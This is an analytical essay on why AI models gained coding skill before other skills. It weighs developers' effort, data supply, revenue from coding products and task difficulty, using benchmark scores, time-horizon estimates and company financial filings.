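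Effort produces results only after some threshold, which depends on how capable models are in general. The formula in the earlier section, years = difficulty / (effort × supply), leaves this out because it counts each unit of effort equally, no matter when a company puts it in. So a push that works in 2026 doesn't show that the same push would have worked in 2023, or that companies neglected the skill before 2026.

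Seeing one company train one model on many fields at once would help show whether progress depends more on the company's focus or on how easily answers can be checked. OpenAI's o1 comes close. SemiAnalysis, a firm that researches chips and AI, notes that when OpenAI applied reinforcement learning to GPT-4o to make o1, the greatest gains came in fields where a program can verify the answer. However, o1 practised on mathematics and coding problems, so the fields with the greatest gains were also the ones it had practised, and the result doesn't separate the two explanations.

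Cursor's Composer suggests that building a strong coding model had become easier. Cursor, which has only about 300 employees, started from an open model that another developer had pretrained, trained it further on code, and then specialised it based on how its own customers worked. Sequoia Capital, an investment firm, calls the result "frontier-class". Even if it is somewhat weaker than that, a small company with a good general model to start from could get close to the leaders by concentrating on coding.

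### Spending on training environments

In September 2025 The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on training environments in the following year. This is the largest figure on record for any one company, and it describes a discussion, not a bill. Most of the prices behind such a budget come from the 18 people at environment start-ups and AI companies whom Epoch AI interviewed, and the price of an ordinary website copy comes from SemiAnalysis:

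| Item | Typical price |
|---|---|
| One task | $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 for complex software work |
| Copy of an ordinary website to practise on | About $20,000 |
| High-quality copy of a product such as Slack | About $300,000 |
| Contract with a supplier | Often six or seven figures a quarter |
| Exclusive rights | Four to five times the non-exclusive price |

At $2,000 each, $1 billion would buy 500,000 tasks. Mechanize estimates that a developer spends about $2,400 on computing for each task during training, so using them all would cost another $1.2 billion. Both sums are small next to Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure, which was nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI.

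Spending on training data is not new either. SemiAnalysis estimates that Scale AI, then one of the largest data contractors, had more than $1.4 billion in revenue in 2024, from many kinds of data.

None of these sources gives the share that goes to coding. One researcher told Epoch AI that code and mathematics were the "most plentiful" environments because the field started with them. Demand for mathematics may now be shrinking, partly because, as one founder found, practice on it carries over less well to other skills. Coding remains a major source of demand, and the fastest growth is in office work such as filing expense reports, building spreadsheets and updating customer records. Some companies now build environments in-house, partly to keep their training priorities secret, so outsiders may never learn the exact split.

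A budget split evenly between coding and office work would produce many more good coding tasks than office tasks. A coding task can reuse an existing project, but for office software someone must first build a working copy of the program. If a $300,000 copy of Slack supports 300 tasks, it adds $1,000 to the cost of each. One researcher complained that many of the website copies on sale have too many bugs to be useful.

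Another founder said that AI companies "index very heavily on what's valuable and what is quantifiable", meaning that they buy tasks that customers will pay for and that a program can score. If so, their purchases depend on both customer demand and ease of scoring, and we can't tell from spending figures how much each one matters.

### A push into financial modelling

A push into a field where no rival had already shown how to make progress would be better evidence about effort. OpenAI's work on investment banking comes close. El Chmouri (2025), in *OpenAI looks to replace the drudgery of junior bankers’ workload*, reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had more than 100 former bankers working on a project code-named Mercury. For $150 an hour, they wrote simple instructions and built the financial models to match, which are spreadsheets that project a company's finances, for deals such as restructurings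 and share offerings. A reviewer sent back errors for correction before the work went into OpenAI's systems. Each person was expected to produce one model a week.

A hundred people who each make one financial model a week produce 5,200 a year. If each model took ten hours, it would cost $1,500, near the top of the normal price range for a task. Yang and colleagues' software tasks, built on volunteers' code, cost less than three cents each. Bankers' spreadsheets are mostly confidential, so OpenAI had to pay people to make new ones.

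OpenAI has published scores on its own test of the spreadsheet work junior bankers do. Typical tasks are linking a company's income, assets and cash flow in one financial model, or working out whether a buyer could acquire a company using mostly borrowed money. The table shows those scores alongside scores from three other tests. GDPval covers 44 occupations, and its score is the share of comparisons in which expert judges rated the AI's work as good as a professional's or better. All scores are percentages.

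| Model | Banking spreadsheets (internal) | FinanceAgent v1.1 | GDPval | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, November 2025 | 59.1 | – | – | 50.8 |
| GPT-5.2, December 2025 | 68.4 | 59.5 | 70.9 | 55.6 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | 79.3 | 54.0 | 70.9 | 56.8 |
| GPT-5.4, March 2026 | 87.3 | 56.0 | 83.0 | 57.7 |

The banking score rose by 28 points in about four months, while the SWE-bench Pro score rose by 7. If the contractors' work caused the banking gain, it did so quickly, but OpenAI has not said which models trained on that work. It did say that with GPT-5.4 it had put "a particular focus" on spreadsheets, presentations and documents.

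But more than half of the gain in spreadsheet modelling between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 had already appeared in GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI built for coding. GPT-5.3-Codex scored no higher than GPT-5.2 on GDPval, so its advantage did not extend to office work in general. Spreadsheet modelling may be close to programming. In *BankerToolBench* (2026), an independent test on tasks such as valuing a company in Excel or preparing a client presentation, 97% of the steps that AI agents took involved using tools or writing and running code. If so, the gain could be transfer from coding, which the published training experiments never tested, though OpenAI may also have given GPT-5.3-Codex some practice on spreadsheets.

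OpenAI's test may also overstate how much its models improved. The Mercury contractors had to follow industry conventions, including margin widths and italics on percentages, and OpenAI's examples of the banking tasks ask for proper formatting and citations. Part of the gain could therefore come from better presentation, much as the Llama model in Wei and colleagues' experiment gained a lot from learning the right answer format. On FinanceAgent, the other finance test in the same table, GPT-5.4 did slightly worse than GPT-5.2.

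Outside judges were harsher. Bankers who graded the results on *BankerToolBench* in April 2026 found none ready to send to a client. GPT-5.4 did best and still failed nearly half of the criteria, according to *GPT-5.4 Fails Client-Ready Test* (2026), an AI-written summary from gentic.news. A few months of paid effort had apparently produced a large improvement on the company's own exercises but a much smaller one in usable work.

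OpenAI also did not keep a clear lead. In the September 2026 table in Mercor's *Best AI models for investment banking analysts*, Gemini 3.8 Flash scores 73.2%, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra 71.8% and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 71.1%. The top ten models come from six companies and score within seven points of each other. Rivals may have bought similar training tasks, which is easy when suppliers sell the same tasks to several customers. Or the skill may have come from better coding and better general models, in which case OpenAI's work with bankers produced it less than a year early.

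## Coding revenue as a pull on what companies train

AI companies work on a skill partly because they expect to sell it. They first competed over chatbots, but coding agents have since become the biggest source of business, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's giant IPO puts the heat on OpenAI*. This revenue can explain the early progress in coding only if companies earned or expected it before that progress. If both the revenue and the expectation came later, they explain only why companies kept working on coding and why others joined in.

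### What the coding products earn

Most of the public figures are run-rates, and companies choose when to announce them. GitHub Copilot went on sale in 2022, before the other products. In July 2024 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told investors that Copilot was already a bigger business than all of GitHub had been when Microsoft bought it in 2018. He gave no dollar figure.

Anthropic announced two annual revenue run-rates for Claude Code in 2025, reported in Banker's *Anthropic достигна оценка от 183 млрд. долара след ново финансиране* (2025) and vc.ru's *Anthropic заявила о прогнозируемой годовой выручке в $1 млрд от Claude Code* (2025). Between the two announcements, Inc. Russia (2025) relayed a Reuters report based on an unnamed source. The investment research firm PitchBook (2026) later published a higher figure. Cursor's numbers come from Artvoice's *Cursor Is Being Acquired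 By SpaceX For $60 Billion* (2026).

| Product | Date | Run-rate revenue | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | September 2025 | Over $500 million | Company-stated |
| Claude Code | October 2025 | Nearly $1 billion | Press-reported |
| Claude Code | December 2025 | Over $1 billion | Company-stated |
| Claude Code | Second quarter of 2026 | $2.5 billion | Investor research |
| Cursor | November 2025 | $1 billion | Press-reported |
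| Cursor | February 2026 | $2 billion | Press-reported |
| Cursor | Late April 2026 | $3 billion | Press-reported |
| Cursor | Early June 2026 | Over $4 billion | Press-reported |

Adding these figures together would count some money twice, because Cursor has paid other companies, including Anthropic, to use their models. For the same reason, Claude Code's sales understate how much Anthropic earns from coding. Anthropic's total run-rate revenue rose from about $1 billion to over $5 billion between January and August 2025. Claude Code, which did not exist in January, accounted for only about an eighth of that increase. Some of the rest came from coding tools that other companies built on Claude.

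The closest figures to Codex's own revenue cover all of OpenAI's business customers. Exame's *Após semestre difícil, OpenAI vê receita anualizada crescer 70%, diz Brockman* (2026) reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said the revenue run-rate from these customers had doubled in the third quarter of 2026 and that they now supplied most of the company's revenue. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) quotes an unnamed person who put total revenue for the quarter at $10 billion. Reports of the company-wide run-rate conflict. Gulf News' *OpenAI regains momentum with record $10b quarter* mentions one report of about $50 billion at the end of September and another of $70 billion.

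### Who pays Anthropic

Much better figures became public on 26 October 2026, when Anthropic filed its share prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. US rules require an outside audit of full-year accounts but not of part-year ones, so an auditor will have checked the 2025 revenue of $4.59 billion, while the 2026 figures are best treated as the company's own.

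Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier, according to The Indian Express (2026). Anthropic amended its S-1 on 2 November to add third-quarter revenue of $16.96 billion, as Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) reports. These figures are not directly comparable with OpenAI's, because Anthropic counts the full value of sales through cloud companies such as Amazon, while OpenAI leaves out the cloud companies' share. Sales through cloud companies made up about 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of the year.

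Anthropic also reported net revenue retention of about 900%. This measure compares what a company's customers from a year ago spend now with what they spent then, ignoring newer customers. Suppose three customers each spent $100 a year ago. One now spends $2,000, another spends $700, and the third has left. Their total spending has risen from $300 to $2,700, so retention is 900% despite the lost customer. PitchBook had based its analysis on a figure of 140%, so outside estimates of Anthropic's business, including PitchBook's figure for Claude Code, can be far off.

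A few very large accounts alone could produce 900%, as in the example, but Anthropic has become less dependent on its biggest customers. Customers outside the top five supplied about 79% of revenue in the third quarter, up from 64% in the first. More than 11,900 organisations each brought in at least $100,000 over the year to September, up from more than 950 a year earlier.

The prospectus does not split revenue between coding and other work, but Anthropic did publish a comparison of spending among users of Claude Enterprise, its plan for large organisations. In the third quarter, users who did not use Claude Code spent less than $75 a month on average. The top 5% of Claude Code users spent about 20 times as much, according to Wallstreetcn's *看了招股书，我终于知道为什么Anthropic不在乎用户了* (2026), which works out at up to $1,500 a month.

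This compares the heaviest coding users with average users of other kinds, so it exaggerates the gap between a typical programmer and a typical office worker. It still shows that a few heavy coding users can bring in a lot of revenue. In an organisation with 200 Claude Code users and 800 other users, the ten heaviest coding users could cost a quarter as much as all 800 others. An Anthropic investor told the Hindustan Times that revenue from agents follows an "extreme power law", and the newspaper adds that the heaviest users at the biggest customers are nearly always software engineers.

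High spending does not prove that the work is worth the money. Customers pay mostly by the amount of text the models process, and an agent that edits and tests code for hours processes far more than a chatbot that answers a question. *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (Axios, 2026) cites an AI consultant who said a client had accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in one month.

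Part of the gap also comes from the order in which the products came out. Anthropic released a preview of Claude Cowork, its agent for office work, in January 2026, eleven months after Claude Code. Rijo (2026), in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*, quotes Anthropic's claim that adoption of Cowork "outpaced the adoption Claude Code achieved at the equivalent point". If that continues, the $75 will turn out to reflect the lack of a good office agent more than weak demand for one.

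### How sales could steer training

Sales could affect training by paying for computing power, showing a company what users need, and making the next improvement more profitable.

Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, which was 55% of its revenue, down from 201% a year earlier. But money earned from coding can pay for training in any skill, so it does not by itself favour training in coding. Anthropic also had ample money, with $95.6 billion in cash and $36.3 billion in short-term investments at the end of September, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026). Coding sales probably helped more by persuading investors to provide that money.

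Computing power was harder to get than cash. Anthropic manages all its chips as one pool and assigns them wherever they are most productive. In the spring, demand for Claude Code was so strong that the company had frequent outages, Mint reports. At such times, serving more customers leaves fewer chips for training, so sales can slow work on the next model even though they help fund it.

Paying users also provide feedback. About 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from customers who paid by use, so sales can fall within weeks if a new model handles long code repairs badly. A customer on a fixed monthly subscription pays the same whether the model improves or not. Programmers are also useful early customers. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team told Fortune (2026) that Anthropic planned to build strong coding skills first, because they let a model use other software, and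 then to test products on technical customers before offering them to a wider audience. Under this plan, some of the company's coding revenue comes from preparing to sell products for office work.

Suppose a better model leads people to spend 10% more. If 100,000 coding users each spend $1,500 a month, that brings in an extra $15 million a month. It would take two million users who each spend $75 a month to bring in the same amount. A company that makes small, reliable improvements will therefore earn more by making them in coding.

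A large improvement could reverse this. If a new office agent were good enough to raise the spending of 100,000 people from $75 to $1,500 a month, it would bring in another $142.5 million a month. This is a much bigger gain, but a company can't be sure that the training will work. Companies may therefore keep most of their routine work on coding while shifting their riskier projects towards other uses.

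### Whether the money came before the skill

OpenAI's first coding model, Codex, dates from 2021, and GitHub did not charge for Copilot until 2022, so coding revenue cannot explain Codex's skill. GPT-3 could write simple Python even earlier, though OpenAI had not tried to teach it to.

Expected revenue could still explain why OpenAI trained Codex before it had any sales, because economic theories about market size concern the sales that inventors expect. But employers were also paying accountants, lawyers and clerks in 2020, so if large wage bills were enough to attract effort, several occupations should have attracted it. OpenAI chose coding, where a model had just shown unexpected promise.

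At Anthropic, too, coding skill came first, and large sales followed quickly once a convenient product existed. Its coding lead dates from the release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024. Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026) reports that revenue grew 1,089% in 2025, which implies sales of only about $390 million in 2024 from all kinds of work. Anthropic previewed Claude Code eight months after releasing the model, and the product's run-rate revenue passed $500 million within about three months of its full release in May 2025.

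Cursor, by contrast, built its business on other companies' models and had plenty of customers before it trained Composer. Its revenue and users clearly helped lead it to train a model, though Composer started from another developer's model that was already fairly capable.

A competitor's revenue seems to have led OpenAI to put more effort into its current Codex agent, and OpenAI's own revenue rose a few months later. Programmers were already adopting Codex quickly when OpenAI's leaders made coding the priority in March 2026, but the company's coding sales were probably too small to have caused the change. Anthropic's sales were already large, and OpenAI's managers pointed to them to explain the decision. Brockman later said the first two quarters had been difficult and that OpenAI had little presence in discussions of coding tools, even with Codex. He credited the recovery to work done before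 July, including the model GPT-5.6 Sol, released on 9 July.

The dates fit a feedback loop better than a single cause. Models learned to program a little, customers paid, companies spent more on coding, and the models improved. Revenue cannot have started this process, but it probably helped spread it across the industry. Capable models and large sales arrived within months of each other from 2025 onwards, so the dates cannot show how much slower later progress would have been without the money.

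### The purchase of Cursor and the price cuts

SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, made the largest single payment for a place in the coding market. It had absorbed Musk's AI company xAI in February 2026, and in April it announced a deal that let it either buy Cursor for $60 billion or pay $10 billion for their joint work. In June it signed a binding agreement to buy Cursor with its own shares (Dina, 2026, *SpaceX makes its $60bn Cursor takeover official*), and it completed the purchase in August (The Business Times, *SpaceX profit beats estimates on 161% revenue jump*). The price was about 15 times Cursor's reported revenue run-rate.

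xAI had the computing power Cursor needed, but TechSpot's *SpaceX acquires AI coding startup Cursor for $60 billion* (2026) notes that it had no competitive coding product. Cursor had customers but said it was "bottlenecked by compute". Its market share reportedly fell from 41% in June 2025 to 26% in May 2026, while Anthropic's rose to about half. Cursor's run-rate quadrupled in the last seven months of that period, so the market was growing even faster than Cursor was. Even with several billion dollars of revenue, Cursor could not get enough chips to keep up, which suggests that sales alone do little for a company's training if larger rivals have already reserved the hardware.

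SpaceX's later accounts give little indication of whether the purchase paid off. The company's AI revenue rose to about $7.6 billion in the third quarter, but most of that came from renting out computing capacity, including to Anthropic, according to KSL's *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges*.

By autumn, companies were also competing on price. OpenAI offered discounts to undercut Anthropic, and its sales to businesses doubled in a quarter. Some customers moved simpler tasks to cheap models from China whose weights anyone can download. Anthropic said its new model, Claude Opus 5.5, cut customers' cost per task by about 40% compared with Claude Opus 5. Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth slowed from more than 140% to about 47%.

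Price was probably not the only reason for the slowdown. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator thezvi attributes it largely to a period when Anthropic's models were less useful than before relative to their rivals, and mentions customers' concerns about how the company stored their data. He expects growth to recover. Mint reports that some customers also disliked Anthropic's restrictions on its Fable 5 model.

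Falling model prices change which coding skills are worth training. If a cheap model can fix a broken export button, a leading company can't charge much for the same work. Investors in both Anthropic and OpenAI told the Hindustan Times that tasks lasting several hours or days, such as building an app from scratch, would matter more as customers gave simpler work to cheaper models. On MirrorCode, a test of such long tasks, OpenAI's newest model still trailed one Anthropic had released in July. The newspaper suggests that Anthropic's narrower research programme may explain the gap.

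### ChatGPT's larger audience

If companies chose what to train for by number of users, OpenAI would have had little reason to favour programmers. ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users, far more than the number of people who write software for a living. Almost 100 million of them, about 8%, pay for subscriptions, which start at about $8 a month. OpenAI began showing advertisements to non-paying users in February 2026, and by August its advertising revenue had a run-rate of $1 billion.

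These figures imply that ChatGPT brings in at least about $9 a year for each weekly user, since subscriptions at the lowest price would bring in nearly $10 billion a year and advertising adds $1 billion. The most it could bring in is about $17 a year for each user, because business customers supply more than half of OpenAI's revenue, which leaves less than $5 billion a quarter from everyone else. One of the heaviest Claude Code users, at up to $18,000 a year, is therefore worth as much as one or two thousand ChatGPT users.

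Pricing widens the difference. If a better model leads a subscriber to ask twice as many questions, OpenAI's costs rise but the subscription fee stays the same, whereas if it leads a business that pays by use to run twice as many coding tasks, that business pays twice as much. Anthropic records the cost of serving its free users under sales and marketing, treating it as a way to find future customers.

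OpenAI is developing a speaker for use with its AI systems, and the Hindustan Times describes its consumer business as still a priority. But GPT-5.2's prose got worse, even though OpenAI has an enormous audience and nearly every user depends on the model's writing. One reason may be that ordinary conversation was already good enough for most people, so further training would have sold few extra subscriptions. In that case, the incentive to train a skill came from how much extra revenue an improvement could produce, which depends on how capable models already are as well as on demand.

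### What customers do not buy

Customers pay for only some of the skills that AI research requires. A company that sells invoicing software will pay for a model that can fix bugs in its date calculations, and AI researchers also spend much of their week debugging. But the same company has no use for a model that can tell whether a training run failed because of a bad idea or a bug in the code. The main buyers for that skill would be AI companies, which are few and compete with one another.

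As customers demand longer coding tasks, the skills those tasks require become more like the skills AI research requires. An agent that builds an app over two days has to plan, notice its own mistakes and recover from them, as does an agent that runs a series of experiments. But a customer can usually say what an app should do, whereas a researcher often has to decide what to look for. Coding revenue therefore gives companies a strong reason to automate programming, a weaker one to automate machine-learning engineering, and very little reason to train research judgement.

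Another reason comes from the companies' own use of their models. When all its chips are busy, a company that uses them for its own research gives up sales, so the amount it uses internally roughly shows how much its managers value the work. *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* (Rai, 2026) reports that Anthropic's internal use of Claude, priced at what customers would pay, first exceeded its monthly staff costs in April 2026. Claude Code's customers had outages that same spring. Not all of the internal use was research, since sales and operations staff use Claude too, but Anthropic evidently did not reserve its capacity for paying customers.

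Anthropic presents coding sales and research automation as a single aim. In Thezvi's reading of the prospectus, the core of the business plan is "closing the loop", or using each model to build a better one, and Anthropic warns that it would lose to its rivals without it. If so, research automation is an investment in future coding sales, and the two aims conflict only over how soon the money has to arrive. However, Anthropic wrote the prospectus to sell shares, and a story of compounding progress helps it do that.

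How long a company can wait depends on its finances and on who controls it. Anthropic's seven co-founders will keep 50.1% of the votes after the listing, so new shareholders could not force it to serve more customers at the expense of research. OpenAI has less room to wait because its adjusted operating loss was about $1.09 for every dollar of revenue in the third quarter of 2026, and it still depends on investors to cover its losses.

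## Comparing progress in coding with progress in other skills

When a company changes its focus, we can compare progress on the same task under different levels of effort. We can also keep the company the same by comparing the skills of a single model, which may repair software, solve mathematical problems, fill in web forms and draft reports. If it is much better at one of these than another, the company's wealth or general competence can't be the reason. The difference must come from the effort spent on each skill, the supply of data for it, or its difficulty. Mathematics, computer use and office work are useful comparisons with coding because each has a different combination of effort, data and difficulty.

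### Time horizons by field

A time horizon turns scores on different tests into one unit, the length of task that a model completes half the time. METR, a research organisation that tests what AI models can do on their own, fits a curve on which success becomes less likely as tasks get longer. If h is the model's horizon, t is the time the task takes a skilled person, and p is the model's chance of success, the curve is:

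ln(p / (1 − p)) = β × log₂(h / t)

The number β measures how quickly a model's success rate falls as tasks get longer, and it averages about 0.6 on METR's software tasks. At that value, a model with a 100-minute horizon completes 65% of 50-minute tasks, 50% of 100-minute tasks and 35% of 200-minute tasks.

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied this curve to existing tests in other fields. Many of those tests publish only an overall score, so the paper assumed that β was 0.6 and found the horizon that would produce that score. In spring 2025 the best models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes on software tasks, competitive programming, contest mathematics and science questions, doubling every two to six months. On OSWorld and WebArena, two tests of operating a computer, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but were growing at a similar rate. If horizons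 double every four months, a skill with a horizon 50 times shorter is a little under two years behind.

In 2025, coding was about level with contest mathematics and science questions, which hardly anyone pays for. It was also not improving unusually fast, since the horizon for contest mathematics was doubling about every three months and the one for METR's software tasks about every four. Sustained effort concentrated on coding alone should have put coding ahead of the other two fields.

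Driving improved much more slowly. METR used records of how far Tesla's self-driving software travels before the driver has to take over, and estimated a doubling time of about 20 months. Tesla has spent heavily on this software for years, so money alone is evidently not enough for fast progress. But METR thinks Waymo, a rival, is probably far ahead of Tesla, and driving software differs from the language models in the other comparisons.

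These estimates are rough. METR considers its figure for OSWorld especially uncertain. A METR researcher estimated how long people need for one set of mathematics problems by timing himself. The method also assumes that tasks that take people longer are harder for models, which is not always true. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 81.7% of questions about videos shorter than two minutes and 67.4% of those about videos of 30 to 60 minutes, so video length is a poor measure of difficulty.

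In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR reports that other fields show similar exponential trends at different levels. It expects time horizons for all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. METR's regular measurements mainly cover software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and even there the uncertainty is large. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from under two hours to over twenty. Error of that size could explain a twofold or threefold gap between fields, but nowhere near a 50-fold one.

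### A general factor and a Claude factor

Another way to compare skills is to see whether the models that are good at one skill are also good at others. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* does this with principal component analysis, a statistical method that looks for a few underlying patterns in a large table of scores. Four invented models and two tests are enough to show how it works:

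| Model | Coding | Mathematics | Sum | Coding minus mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 20 | 20 | 40 | 0 |
| X | 55 | 45 | 100 | 10 |
| Y | 45 | 55 | 100 | −10 |
| New | 80 | 80 | 160 | 0 |

The method first finds the weighted sum of scores that spreads the models out most. Here that is the plain sum of the two tests, which accounts for about 97% of the variation. The method then removes this pattern and finds the weighted sum that best separates the models in what remains. This is coding minus mathematics, which accounts for the other 3% and distinguishes X from Y, whose sums are equal.

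In Epoch AI's real data, one general factor accounts for about half the variation in models' scores. Every test contributes to it in the same direction and with similar weights, such as 0.30 for a set of difficult science questions, 0.23 for SWE-bench Verified and 0.19 for the hardest mathematics test. A model that is better at science questions therefore tends to be better at repairing software too. Krakauer (2026) points out in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that psychologists use "general intelligence" in this sense, to describe correlations between abilities rather than the number of abilities.

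Models score higher on a smaller factor, which is only borderline significant, if they do well at operating computers and at simulated office tasks, and lower if they do well at understanding video and at advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models are all Anthropic's Claude models, and the five lowest-scoring are all OpenAI's. The seven tests that dominate the factor don't include repairing software, so it mostly captures skill at multi-step tasks that use tools, which may have come from Anthropic's work on coding agents.

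Epoch AI gives two possible explanations for the general factor, which it calls the "deep" and "contingent" worlds. The table of scores would look much the same in either. In the deep world, every skill depends on one ability, so focused effort could hardly change the order in which skills arrive, and coding would come first only because it needs less of that ability than other work does. In the contingent world, developers pay for progress in each skill separately, so the order would largely follow their spending.

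The Claude factor is modest evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic concentrated on coding agents, and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a by-product. This agrees with the training experiments, where practice on one skill improved others only a little. But the Claude factor is small compared with the general one, so a company's focus seems to explain only part of its models' abilities.

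Much of the general factor's size may also come from differences in models' release dates. Models released years apart differ on almost any task, as Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* notes, so two unrelated skills will look related if both improve over time. This could inflate the correlations Epoch AI reports between tests, whose median is 0.79 for tests of the same kind and 0.68 for tests of different kinds. Researchers also disagree on the number of factors. The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts a 2023 study that found three (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling) with another from the same year that found one.

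### Mathematics, which earns little

FrontierMath is a collection of very difficult mathematics problems that Epoch AI commissioned from mathematicians and whose answers a program can check. Its top level, Tier 4, contains research-level problems. When Tier 4 launched in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of them, according to the technology outlet QbitAI. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 97.6%.

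Epoch AI corrected errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems between the two scores, but this explains little of the rise. Even if those errors had made 42% of the original Tier 4 problems impossible to solve, a score of 5% would have meant solving about 9% of the solvable problems.

Market demand does not explain the progress in mathematics, because the market for solutions to research problems is tiny. Mathematics also seems to have much less public text than programming, though the StarCoder2 figures overstate the gap because that team was deliberately collecting code.

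As with coding, a program can check answers in mathematics, and companies made both skills into practice tasks for models early. Mathematics therefore weakens the case that revenue determines which skills improve first, but not the case that effort does. Developers worked hard on mathematics for reasons other than direct sales, including its value as practice in reasoning.

Anthropic's models help separate the effect of a company's effort from the effect of easy checking. Mathematical answers were just as easy to check at Anthropic as at OpenAI, but in Epoch AI's analysis Claude models were relatively weak at advanced mathematics. Easy checking made rapid progress possible, though a company still had to choose to pursue it. Claude models were no longer weak at this in OpenAI's September 2026 comparison, where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 solved 87.8% of Tier 4, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol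 at 83.0%. Claude Opus 5 solved 73.2%.

Success on these problems has some value outside tests. OpenAI reports that Astra helped prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers differ by at most 186, improving on the previous best bound of 240. But, as in the tests of AI research, someone else had already chosen the question.

### Operating a computer

AI companies have wanted models to operate ordinary software since at least Karpathy's early web agent at OpenAI. A model that could do this could do much of what office workers do, so its potential market is far larger than the market for coding tools. If expected sales determined which skills models gained first, computer use should have arrived at least as early as coding.

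Progress on short tasks was slow at first and then fast. The original OSWorld test consists of simple tasks in desktop programs. People completed about 73% of them and took a median of 112 seconds, while the best AI systems in 2025 completed just over 40%, according to *Where's my ten minute AGI?*. METR cites an early sample of 550 failures by AI agents, more than three-quarters of which involved inaccurate mouse clicks. By mid-2026 Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.5% on a revised version of the test.

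Longer tasks remained much harder. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), from XLANG Lab and its collaborators, introduced 108 tasks that take a person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent has to submit an expense claim by following a PDF tutorial and using an old reimbursement website. It has to find the right amount among messy receipts and check it against emails and a bank account, and a new email changes the task partway through. The agent also has to find the employee's details in an earlier report and notice an inconsistency that only the user can resolve.

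In June 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6% of these tasks. It earned 54.8% in partial credit, which averages the share of checkpoints an agent passes, with about 27 checkpoints per task. The researchers found that agents failed because they forgot stated conditions, missed messages that arrived partway through, guessed when they should have asked the user, and skipped checks, and seldom because of clicking or coding. The agents used less than 7% of their budget to find and repair their own errors.

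METR's curve gives a rough idea of whether computer use has been catching up with coding. If every OSWorld 2.0 task took 96 minutes and β were 0.6, a score of 20.6% would mean a horizon of about 20 minutes. METR's 2025 comparison implies a computer-use horizon of about two minutes. Doubling every four months for 15 months would have brought it to about 27 minutes, so computer use was roughly on its earlier trend. Anthropic's twelve-hour software horizon from early 2026 is 36 times as long as 20 minutes, compared with about 50 times in 2025. The two tests are quite different, and the OSWorld 2.0 paper warns that tasks people find easy often remain hard for agents. Still, there is no sign that computer use had caught up by June 2026.

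Scores have risen since. Steel.dev's tracker, *OSWorld 2.0*, lists a run by Snorkel AI, one of the benchmark's co-authors, in which GPT-5.6 Sol completed 27.34% of the tasks. OpenAI reports 72.6% for Astra, but that score includes partial credit and covers a set of tasks that work without an internet connection. *RSIAgent* (2026) counts 82 tasks in that set. GPT-5.6 Sol's comparable score, with partial credit on the same set, is 65.7%. OpenAI also says Astra takes about 40 minutes per task, compared with 75 for Sol.

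Developers had stated ambitions for computer use, but the skill did not arrive early, which leaves data supply and task difficulty as explanations. There is good evidence that data is scarce. OSWorld 2.0 notes that people seldom share complete professional workflows publicly, because these involve sensitive data, private tools or the customs of one field. They mostly share introductory tutorials. Programmers, by contrast, publish the intermediate steps of their work on GitHub.

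Some of the difficulty may also come from the task itself. A programmer's project consists of text files, and a failing test shows that something is wrong. On a desktop, the important fact may be in an email that arrives after the agent has stopped reading its inbox, and nothing alerts the agent to its mistake. But long coding tasks also require keeping track of conditions over several hours, and models have become much better at that. This suggests that agents could learn to do it on a desktop with enough practice, though nobody has yet tried giving them the same amount for both skills.

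### Freelance and office work

AI's progress in office work looks very different depending on the test. On GDPval, in which experts compare a model's work with a professional's, the leading model in 2025, Claude Opus 4.1, scored 47%, according to Windfall Trust's *Brief #1*. OpenAI later reported 83.0% for GPT-5.4. Scores are much lower on the Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale Labs, which uses real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. When the index launched in 2025, the best agent produced work as good as the professional's on 2.5% of projects, and by mid-2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

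Windfall Trust points out that GDPval's instructions are detailed, while freelance clients tend to leave a lot unsaid. The freelance projects in Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* are also long, with a median of 11.5 hours of human work, and often require images, video or 3D models. Even GDPval does not cover a whole job. Brand and Burnham (2026) argue in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the tasks in such tests are too self-contained for high scores to mean that AI could do an entire occupation.

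GDPval has also become less useful for measuring progress against people. Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, runs a version called *GDPval-AA v2.1* that ranks models against one another. In the latest results, Claude Opus 5.5 has 1,866 points, Muse Wonder Full has 1,857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro has 1,856. Under the usual formula for such ratings, a lead of nine or ten points means winning about 51% of head-to-head comparisons, so no company has a meaningful advantage.

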